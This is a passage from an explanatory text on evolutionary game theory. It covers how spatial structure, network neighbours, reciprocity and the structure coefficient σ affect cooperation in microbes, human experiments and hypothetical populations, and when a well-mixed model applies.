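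The abstract also reports that normal yeast makes less invertase when glucose is plentiful, so these cells cooperate only when they compete with defectors. A model with fixed strategies does not include this change in behavior.

Gore also found that spatial structure always helped cooperation in this system, contrary to Hauert and Doebeli's result for the snowdrift game on a lattice. The two findings are compatible because the effect of fixed neighbours in the snowdrift game depends on the update rule. Structure probably also changes the payoffs. On a surface, sugar stays closer to the cell that released it, so cooperators and their offspring may keep more of it than in a shaken culture.

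### Groups that start from one or two cells

Yeast cooperators survive mixing because they keep some of the benefit, but a cell that dies to help others keeps none. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) describes an experiment with two engineered strains of *E. coli* in the presence of an antibiotic. Cooperators die and release an enzyme that breaks the antibiotic down. The antibiotic also kills cheaters, but they release no enzyme. In a well-mixed culture, both strains benefit equally from the cleaner medium, but only cooperators die to release the enzyme, so cheaters should outcompete them.

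The researchers instead divided the population into many subgroups, each growing from one or two cells, and used an automated laboratory to monitor them. They found that this strong segregation favours the self-destructive strain. It does so by raising assortment. In a subgroup that grows from one cell, every member has the same strategy, so assortment is 1. With two random founders that grow equally fast, half of a cell's companions descend from its own founder and half from a random one, so assortment is 1/2. With 20 founders it is 1/20. A subgroup therefore needs to be small only when it starts and can contain millions of cells by the time cooperation matters.

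*Time of first contact determines cooperator success in a three-member microbial consortium* (2025) combined plate experiments with simulations. In the simulations, the cooperators' success depended on how far apart they started and how quickly their growth closed the gap. On the plates, cheaters ended up with a larger share when cooperators grew more slowly on their own. Counting each type without recording positions would miss both effects.

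*Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis through frequency-dependent physical interactions* (2026) varied the density of a yeast population to change how often cells physically met. As the title indicates, density limited whether cooperators and cheaters could coexist. The replicator equation tracks only each type's share of the population, so it would predict the same outcome for dense and sparse cultures with the same mix.

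Closeness can also hinder cooperation. *Influence of cell–cell distance on the ecology and evolution of microbial communities* (2026) reviews a model in which cells exchange shared products only over short distances. Several types that make the same products can then persist side by side, which delays the evolution of cooperation between specialised types.

In microbes, the well-mixed prediction held when experimenters physically mixed the population and used measured payoffs, as in the *E. coli* flasks and the yeast cultures. It failed on undisturbed plates, where neighbours stayed together, and in subgroups with very few founders.

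### People with fixed and changing neighbours

Experiments with people usually place each player on a virtual network. In each round, the player chooses to cooperate or defect with all neighbours at once, then sees what they did and, in most designs, what they earned. In a control condition, the computer reshuffles positions every round, so each player's neighbours change but their number stays the same. This tests whether the well-mixed prediction holds only when partners are random.

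Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 students into 25 groups of 16 and placed each group on a small lattice where every player had four neighbours. The payoffs were R = €0.30, S = €0, T = €0.40 and P = €0.10, equivalent to a donation game with b = €0.30 and c = €0.10, with €0.10 added to every payoff. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, while players in the other ten got new neighbours every round. Cooperation began at about 70% in both conditions and declined over time, with no significant difference between them.

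A lattice of 16 players has little room for clusters of cooperators to form, so Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 volunteers on a 13 by 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. The payoffs were R = 7, T = 10 and S = P = 0, in euro cents. With fixed neighbours, cooperation started above 50% and fell for about 25 rounds. When the same people then played with new neighbours every round, it stayed near 20%. In a third part, with fixed neighbours again, it started at 32% and fell to about the same level.

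*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) used the same payoffs with 1,229 pupils from 42 Spanish schools. On a lattice, 625 pupils played with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on an uneven network, with between 2 and 16 neighbours each, to test the influential claim that hubs promote cooperation. On both networks, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40%, then more slowly to about 30%. The two curves were nearly identical, and pupils with many neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less than others. In the reshuffled control, cooperation was already at about 30% at the start.

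Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, also found that the shape of the network had no significant effect on average contributions. They had groups of 24 people play a public goods game on five layouts, from separate cliques to a random network.

### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that most of these experiments had used payoffs for which theory predicts no effect, because b/c did not exceed the number of neighbours, k. They placed people on a ring, with each player linked to the nearest one, two or three players on each side. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points.

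Their first experiment, with 109 students, used b/c = 6 and gave each student two neighbours. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when they changed every round. The difference was narrowly significant in the second half (P = 0.039).

In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds, with b/c ratios of 2, 4 or 6 combined with two, four or six neighbours (k). Cooperation stabilised after a few rounds when b/c exceeded k, but kept declining when b/c was equal to or below k. By the final round, cooperation was higher when b/c exceeded k than when the two were equal (P = 0.034), and it was similar whether b/c was equal to k or below it. Reshuffling the neighbours made cooperation decline even when b/c exceeded k.

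Rand and colleagues also measured assortment directly. It was clearly above zero when b/c exceeded k and indistinguishable from zero otherwise. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators only when b/c was at or below k.

Not every earlier experiment used a donation game, so Rand and colleagues compared them with a ratio that works for any prisoner's dilemma in which the denominator is positive:

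(R + T − S − P)/(T + P − R − S).

In the donation game it reduces to b/c. The table lists this ratio for the experiments above.

| Experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Ratio exceeds neighbours? | Did fixed neighbours sustain more cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | No | No |
| Grujić and colleagues (2010) | 5.67 | 8 | No | No |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No | Layout made no difference |
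| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Yes | No |
| Rand and colleagues | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | In three of nine combinations | Yes, in those three |

Payoffs therefore explain the first three results, but not those of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues. When players have different numbers of neighbours, the average number understates the threshold. Allen and Nowak instead approximate the threshold by the average degree of a player's neighbours, which gives about 4.6 for the experiment's degree distribution, still below 5.67.

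For these payoffs, the equations for games on networks also predict 83% cooperators on the lattice with four neighbours under death–birth updating, 45% under imitation and none under pairwise comparison. The pupils ended near 30%. For the 169 volunteers with eight neighbours, the imitation rule predicts 24%, close to the 20% that Grujić and colleagues observed. This match does not support the network model, because reshuffled players in their control also cooperated about 20% of the time.

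### How people change strategy

The rule b/c > k assumes that individuals copy neighbours who earn more. Traulsen and colleagues tested this assumption on the 5,760 decisions made by players with fixed neighbours. At the start, 62% of decisions were consistent with copying the most successful player nearby, or keeping one's own strategy if it had done best. The share of other decisions started at 38% and fell by about 4% per round, to roughly 15% by the end.

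To see spontaneous changes, they looked at players who had made the same choice as all four of their neighbours and so had nobody different to copy. Cooperators in this position switched to defection 28% of the time, and defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time, both far higher rates than most models assume. The figure for cooperators is less certain because it rests on only 45 cases, compared with 1,400 for defectors.

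This is enough to remove the benefit of fixed neighbours, because a cooperator can gain from a cluster only if the others in it keep cooperating. At a switching rate of 28%, the chance that a cooperator and four cooperating neighbours all cooperate again is 0.72⁵, or 19%. Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who chose at random 76% of the time at first and less often later, and who otherwise copied their best neighbour. The simulated decline in cooperation matched the experiment and was almost the same with fixed and random neighbours. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues later analysed the same 400 players in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) and found that people changed strategy in the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or random.

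People may not be copying successful neighbours. In Grujić and colleagues' 2010 experiment, more than 70% of actions were consistent with copying the best neighbour, but with only two actions to choose from, many choices match the best neighbour's by chance. When the researchers randomly moved players' sequences of actions to other positions on the lattice, they found just as much apparent copying.

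Instead, players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had also cooperated. Players who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had. The researchers called this moody conditional cooperation. In the first part of the experiment, 125 of the 169 players behaved like this, 41 always or mostly defected, and three always or mostly cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues saw the same pattern on both networks, and found that the payoff differences players saw did not predict their next action.

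If people respond to what their neighbours do and not to what they earn, a successful cluster cannot spread through imitation. A model with moody conditional cooperators predicted that neither an even nor an uneven network would change cooperation, as Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues later found.

Low switching rates among cooperators help explain why the ring worked. Rand and colleagues found that cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection only 5.1% of the time when b/c exceeded k, compared with 14.1% otherwise. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 16% to 17% of the time in both cases. With a switching rate of 5.1%, the theoretical threshold for b/c rises from 2 to 3.35 with two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 with four. All the combinations that sustained cooperation were above these higher thresholds.

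This may also explain why the pupils' cooperation declined. Their ratio of 5.67 was only slightly above 4.99, so with four neighbours, a somewhat higher switching rate could have stopped the network from sustaining cooperation. Rand and colleagues suggest that the pupils, aged 17 and 18, may have experimented more than their own older participants. They also point out that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, so the 1,229 players provide only two independent observations. Neither argument is conclusive, because nobody has varied the switching rate while holding everything else constant. Low switching may have sustained cooperation on the ring, or stable cooperation may have given players less reason to switch.

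*Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) models switching as deliberate trial and error. A player tries the other action for a while and keeps it if its payoff is higher. Short trials favour defection, because a new defector gains at once. During long trials, neighbours have time to copy the player, so cooperation becomes worthwhile and the b/c threshold falls back towards k. If players also experiment less when they earn more, the threshold in the model can fall below k/2. Hou and colleagues describe the experiments of Traulsen and Rand as similar games that both satisfied b/c > k, but Traulsen's did not, since its ratio was 3 with four neighbours. Part of the difference between the two experiments that they set out to explain therefore comes from the payoffs.

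### Reciprocity as another explanation

A person with fixed neighbours also meets the same people repeatedly, so cooperation may last because players reward and punish each other. Rand and colleagues reply that repetition alone did not sustain cooperation in earlier experiments or in their own treatments with b/c below k. But a simple form of reciprocity could produce the same threshold. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour receives b and pays c to each of k neighbours, so it avoids a loss only if b/c is at least k. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose money would behave as the rule predicts, without copying anyone.

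The Spanish data are evidence against this account as a full explanation, because cooperation declined even though a cooperator could never earn less than zero (S = P = 0).

Reciprocity has a much larger effect when people can treat each neighbour differently. Kobe University (2025) reports an experiment with over 2,000 students in China, in which some players had to choose one action for all their neighbours and others could choose separately for each. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was 14% when everyone had to act uniformly and over 80% when everyone could choose freely. A player who can choose separately can withdraw help from a defector without hurting cooperators. Models of games on networks assume that each individual uses one strategy with everybody. If that assumption fails, a network of people is closer to a set of separate repeated games between pairs, and b/c > k is no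 longer the relevant condition.

Changing partners can also be a form of reciprocity. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when people could change their links often, because they dropped defectors and connected to cooperators. When links could change only rarely, cooperation declined, as it did on a fixed network. The opting-out game relies on the same mechanism.

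Finally, people may behave differently when they play several games at once. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025) tested this with two games. In a repeated game where players could give up 2 points to give their partner 4, people who played only that game cooperated 78.6% of the time. People who also played a second game cooperated in the first 60.5% of the time if both games were with the same partner and 62.4% if the partners were different. Adding up separate two-player games may therefore misjudge how people behave with many partners, even when the payoffs are correct.

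For people, the well-mixed model failed to predict the level of cooperation. With reshuffled neighbours, about a fifth of the choices that Grujić and colleagues recorded over 60 rounds were cooperative, whereas the replicator equation predicts a decline to zero. The model did better in predicting that fixed and reshuffled neighbours would give the same outcome. This held in all the comparisons where the payoff ratio (b/c) was at or below the number of neighbours (k), and in the Spanish experiment, where b/c was above k. The prediction failed on the ring when b/c exceeded k, and when players could choose their partners.

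## Choosing a model for a given population

Few real populations pass every check. When one fails, the modeller has to judge how much the failure matters and which model to use instead. If neighbours stay together, the modeller can often get a quick first answer from a single number.

### The structure coefficient

Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy Selection in Structured Populations*, studied two strategies in a population where offspring occasionally adopt a random strategy. These mutations prevent either strategy from disappearing for good. Selection is said to favour a strategy if it makes up more than half the population on average over a long time. They proved that weak selection favours cooperation if

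σR + S > T + σP.

The structure coefficient, σ, depends on the population's structure, size, update rule and mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. It measures how heavily meetings between individuals of the same type count relative to meetings between different types.

The proof assumes weak selection, under which only terms proportional to the payoffs matter, so the condition compares weighted sums of R, S, T and P. Swapping the names of the two strategies cannot change the outcome, so R and P must have the same weight, and so must S and T. σ is the ratio of these two weights. The proof covers update rules in which payoffs affect either births or deaths, but not both, and the unaffected step is the same for all individuals.

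A well-mixed population has σ = 1 − 2/N, which is close to 1 unless the population is very small. The condition is then R + S > T + P, so selection favours the strategy that earns more when half the population follows each. For death–birth updating on a large network where everyone has k neighbours,

σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1).

In the donation game the condition becomes σ(b − c) − c > b, or b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1). Substituting the network's σ gives b/c > k, the rule from the section on neighbours.

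For any game in which R exceeds P, cooperation is favoured only if σ exceeds (T − S)/(R − P). For the common prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, this threshold is 2.5. Under death–birth updating, σ is 3 on a ring but only 2 with three neighbours, so only a ring favours cooperation in this game. Solving the condition for k gives the ratio that Rand and colleagues compared with the number of neighbours in their experiments.

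For a population of N individuals, Tarnita and colleagues give σ = [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N]. For a stag hunt in which a lone stag hunter gets nothing, the last column of the table shows the value of a hare, as a fraction of the value of a stag, above which selection no longer favours stag hunting in a large population.

| Neighbours (k) | σ, large population | σ, N = 100 | Highest value of a hare |
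|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.92 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Everyone else | 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

σ exceeds 1 by 2/(k − 1), so the excess roughly halves each time the number of neighbours, k, doubles. It is only about 0.22 with ten neighbours and 0.04 with 50, where a modeller could rarely detect it.

A structured population can also have a σ of 1 when most individuals have few neighbours. Nowak and colleagues give this value for birth–death updating on any large network where every individual has the same number of neighbours. It also holds for death–birth updating on a star. σ also depends on the mutation rate. Tarnita and colleagues simulated six individuals with three neighbours each and found a σ of 0.937 when 10% of offspring adopted a random strategy, while the formula for rare mutation gives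 1.

### What the coefficient leaves out

The coefficient σ can be used to find which strategy is more common, but not whether the other survives. In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2.5, R + S is 2.25 and T + P is 3, so selection in a large well-mixed population favours defectors, as it does in the donation game. But cooperators settle at 29% in the snowdrift game and die out in the donation game. Tarnita and colleagues point out that σ is not enough to determine stability, coexistence or dependence on the starting point, because these require the full set of payoffs.

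The starting arrangement can also matter. *Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games* (2019) uses Chen and colleagues' version of σ, which takes a different value for each initial placement of cooperators on a network. The formula above applies to a single cooperator.

Many calculations of σ compare the two strategies' chances of taking over the population. This comparison assumes that each mutant's descendants die out or take over before the next mutation. McAvoy and Wakeley (2020) note in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* that a stable mixture of the strategies can last so long that this assumption holds only if the mutation rate shrinks exponentially with population size. For games with such a mixture, the chance of taking over may not be the right quantity to calculate.

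McAvoy and Wakeley also identify a common situation that σ alone can't describe, in which each cooperator produces a fixed amount of help and divides it equally among its neighbours. On an uneven network, a cooperating hub then gives each neighbour less than a cooperator with two neighbours does. Because payoffs depend on position, they replace σ with a pair of coefficients for every pair of positions. In their examples, the mutation rate could determine whether selection favoured cooperators.

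Stronger selection can change the kind of outcome. Wang and colleagues simulated death–birth updating on a lattice of 10,000 individuals with R = 1, S = P = 0 and T = 1.7. At a selection strength of 0.01 the population soon became all one type, much as it would by chance, but at 0.1 it kept a fluctuating mixture of both. With four neighbours each, σ would be 1.67, just below the 1.7 that cooperators need in this game, so the coefficient would predict a slight disadvantage for cooperators but not a lasting mixture.

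Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, worked out when a ranking of strategies found under weak selection also holds under stronger selection. In a well-mixed population with two strategies and two-player games, it holds for any rule based on imitation. In three-player games it can fail, and two copying curves that look almost identical can lead to different results. With three strategies, the ranking changed at least once in about a quarter of randomly generated two-player games. Their proofs do not cover structured populations, and they cite examples of such populations in which the ranking changes even with two strategies.

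In *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021) found examples on simple networks where selection of intermediate strength could favour helpers under birth–death updating. When selection is weak, this update rule never favours cooperation on an evenly connected network. In the examples, selection was weak enough for a rare helper to become established by chance, but strong enough for its descendants to spread. A σ of 1 is therefore weak evidence against cooperation when payoffs strongly affect reproduction.

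### From a failed check to a model

The modeller should check the payoffs first, since no model is reliable if they are wrong. Next come whether individuals interact mainly with neighbours and how long their interactions last, because either can reverse the direction of change. Sampling usually shifts a rest point, though it can reverse the outcome when payoffs are based on very few games. Population size mostly affects how reliably the predicted outcome occurs.

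| Finding | Model | First calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs depend on how many in a group cooperate | Group model | Average gain from cooperating over the observed group sizes |
| Individuals keep the same neighbours for longer than they keep a strategy | Network model with the observed update rule | σ, or the exact threshold for the network |
| Some pairs stay together longer than others | Time-constrained game | The duration ratio h |
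| Few games count before each change, and individuals respond sharply to payoffs or compete with recent partners | Sampled payoffs | Resting point for the actual number of games |
| N × w is not well above 1 | Finite-population process | Each type's chance of taking over |
| None of these | Replicator equation | Resting points of u − v |

If two checks fail, it helps to calculate each correction separately. A correction that moves the resting point by one or two percentage points can usually be set aside, but two large ones call for a simulation, because their effects need not add up. For networks under weak selection, Wang and colleagues explain that a published condition for the game and update rule needs only the network's own numbers, while a new payoff function takes further algebra and a new update rule requires a new derivation. They also warn that triangles affect the threshold in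 public goods games, so a formula from pair approximation can be inaccurate there.

Measuring assortment does not replace modelling its cause. Nowak and colleagues argue that assortment is a consequence, and that the question is how it arises. The network with five neighbours and b = 5c supports their argument, because cooperators there earned more than defectors and still did not spread.

Human groups are harder to place in the table because people join and leave them. In a model that Nowak and colleagues describe, individuals copy both the behaviour and the group memberships of successful people, and sometimes join a random group. The population is effectively well mixed, with σ near 1, both when people rarely try new groups, because everyone ends up in the same ones, and when they try new groups constantly, because no group lasts. Cooperation does best between these extremes. Before rejecting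 the well-mixed model, a modeller therefore needs to know how often people change groups as well as whether they belong to them.

The three populations below are hypothetical, and all their numbers are illustrative.

### Cells that share a product in a shaken flask

A flask holds 100 million cells. Cooperators make a product that feeds all cells. They keep 2% of what they make, and the rest escapes into the liquid. One unit of product is the amount each cell gets when all cells cooperate. A cell with s units grows at a rate of s/(0.1 + s), and making the product lowers a cooperator's growth rate by 0.05.

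Shaking removes lasting neighbours, and every cell draws on the same pool, so sampling and pair durations do not matter. The game involves more than two players, but the whole flask is one group, which leaves no variation between groups. The replicator equation therefore applies, with a curved payoff difference:

u − v = 0.002/[(0.1 + 0.98x)(0.12 + 0.98x)] − 0.05.

The difference is positive when cooperators are rare and falls to zero at x = 0.09, so the population settles at 9% cooperators. If growth rose in proportion to the product, with the same growth when all cooperate, the 2% that a cooperator keeps would add only 0.018 to its growth. That is less than the cost, so cooperators would die out. As with the yeast, the shape of the growth curve determines the outcome, so the experimenter should measure it carefully.

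The population approaches the mixture slowly, taking about 120 generations to go from 99% cooperators to 50%. After a week at ten generations a day, 87% of the cells would still cooperate, and a researcher who stopped there might conclude that cooperation was nearly stable.

Transferring cells to fresh food can make chance important again. If each transfer carries 100,000 cells, sampling changes the cooperators' share by about 0.1 percentage points. If it carries 20 cells, the new flask has no cooperators 14% of the time. A researcher who starts many flasks with so few cells has divided the population into small founding groups and needs a model of those groups.

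### Territory holders with six lasting neighbours

Each animal in this population holds a territory for life and can help its six neighbours, for example by joining in when they drive off a predator. Helping costs c = 1 per neighbour and gives that neighbour a benefit b of 4 or 8. Selection is weak.

Individuals keep the same neighbours, so a network model is needed. Cooperation is favoured when the structure coefficient σ exceeds (b + c)/(b − c). With c = 1, this threshold is 1.67 for b = 4 and 1.29 for b = 8. Under death–birth updating σ is 1.4, so only the larger benefit is enough. Under birth–death updating σ is 1, so neither benefit is enough. The replicator equation on graphs also gives the size of the cooperators' advantage, u − v.

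| Benefit (b) | Well mixed | Death–birth | Birth–death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −0.43 | −1.5 |
| 8 | −1 | +0.43 | −1.5 |

The observer therefore has to find out how territories pass from one holder to another. Death–birth updating fits if a hard winter kills holders at random and the offspring of the best-supplied neighbours take the vacant territories. Birth–death updating fits if the offspring of well-supplied holders displace a random neighbour.

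The one favourable result may not hold if young animals travel beyond adjacent territories or if the population is small. If offspring from the 12 nearest territories compete for each vacancy, including the six whose holders help one another, the threshold hg/l rises to 6 × 12/6 = 12, and a benefit of 8 is no longer enough. By the formula for finite networks, the threshold is 7.25 with 60 territories and 8.1 with 40, so a benefit of 8 is enough only with more than 42 territories.

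Even where selection favours cooperation, its effect would be hard to see. With w = 0.01, half the population cooperating and a benefit of 8, the cooperators' share in a large population rises by 0.4 percentage points per generation. In a population of 60, chance alone moves the share by about eight points per generation. Counting cooperators in a field study lasting a few generations could not distinguish the death–birth prediction from the birth–death one, so the study should record who replaces whom.

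Contests over territories may also come out differently when individuals have few neighbours. *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) models Hawks, Doves and Bourgeois, a strategy that fights for a territory it owns and gives way when it is the intruder, under birth–death updating and weak selection. In an infinite well-mixed population, Bourgeois resists invasion by Hawks and Doves when the cost of fighting exceeds the value of the territory. On a network, it lost this resistance when the number of neighbours fell below a critical value that depended on population size.

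They suggest that this applies to territorial species. However, their calculations start with ten mutants in populations of 11 to 200, so the smallest population has only one resident. The result is more relevant to the larger populations.

### People who stay longer with cooperators

People in a large town meet strangers and play the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1. Two cooperators stay together for four rounds, and all other pairs part after one. After five meetings, each person looks at another person at random and copies that person's behaviour if that person earned more per round over their own last five meetings.

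*Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game* points out that a model in which individuals play everyone before changing strategy assumes that selection is much slower than interaction. This population does not meet that assumption, and it also fails the check on durations. The structure coefficient can't be used here either, because its proof requires that the two strategies differ only in their payoffs, and in this population partners stay with cooperators and leave defectors.

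With durations alone, the ratio h is 4, and cooperators earn more than defectors when assortment exceeds c/b, or 0.25. By the formula for time-constrained games, that happens when cooperators make up between 18% and 82% of the population. From any starting share above 18%, cooperators settle at 82%.

In a sample of five meetings, a cooperator that meets j cooperators earns (13j − 5)/(5 + 3j) per round, and a defector that meets j cooperators earns 4j/5. If both meet three cooperators, the cooperator earns slightly more, 2.43 against 2.4. If both meet four, the defector earns more, 3.2 against 2.76. Adding up the probabilities of all combinations in which the cooperator earns more gives the chance that a random cooperator has a higher score than a random defector, and the resting points follow from that chance.

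| Model | Cooperators spread from above | Population settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Random partners, equal durations | never | 0% cooperators |
| Unequal durations, true average payoffs | 18% | 82% |
| Unequal durations, five meetings, everyone revises equally often | 22% | 83% |
| Unequal durations, five meetings, each person revises after their own five | 15% | 94% |

Scoring people over five meetings hardly changes the final mix of cooperators and defectors, even though people here respond to any difference in score. The timing of revisions has a larger effect. Cooperators' meetings last longer, so cooperators take more time to complete five and reconsider their strategy less often than defectors do. A model with a fixed revision schedule would leave out this effect.

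Every row but the first also rests on the assumption that the pairing settles long before behaviour changes, which is doubtful when partnerships last up to four rounds and people reconsider after as few as five. The calculation is good enough to show that the well-mixed prediction of no cooperation is unreliable, but a modeller who needs accurate percentages should simulate the individuals.

### The well-mixed model as a reference point

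The well-mixed calculation was useful in all three examples, but it was the right model only for the flask. Nowak and colleagues call the well-mixed population the "reference point" for any analysis of how structure affects evolution, and every structured model they consider contains it as a special case. Other structures help or hinder cooperation relative to this baseline, where σ = 1.

Researchers often compare a structured population with a well-mixed one in which players have the same number of partners. *Evolution of trust in structured populations* (2023) analyses the well-mixed case first "to establish a basis for comparison". Every player has k partners in both cases, but these are drawn afresh from the population in the well-mixed case and stay the same in the structured one. The number of partners therefore cannot explain a difference between the two.

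Roca and colleagues argue that results in this field do not carry over from one model to the next. In evolutionary games, the update rule, the network and the type of game can each change the outcome qualitatively, whereas physicists are used to systems in which small details have little effect on overall behaviour. They call unchecked generalisations from a particular model "very risky", and conclude that each application needs a model based on the facts of the case.

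The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Roca and colleagues also use the complete network as the reference for their simulations. They object to using it as a prediction, and the territory-holder example supports this objection. The well-mixed advantage of −1 lies between the results for the two update rules, so it is neither a worst case nor a best case for cooperation. A modeller who uses it as the cautious choice may overestimate or underestimate cooperation.

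Researchers disagree more sharply about weak selection, the assumption behind most of the σ values. Nowak and colleagues defend it for people, because a person rarely has everything at stake in one game. Roca and colleagues find that results under weak and strong selection are not comparable. McAvoy and colleagues accept that selection is often weak, since one trait among many seldom determines how many offspring an organism has. But they cite the peppered moth, whose colour mattered far more after soot darkened the trees where it hid. The strength of selection depends on the trait and its environment, so it can change while the population's structure stays the same.
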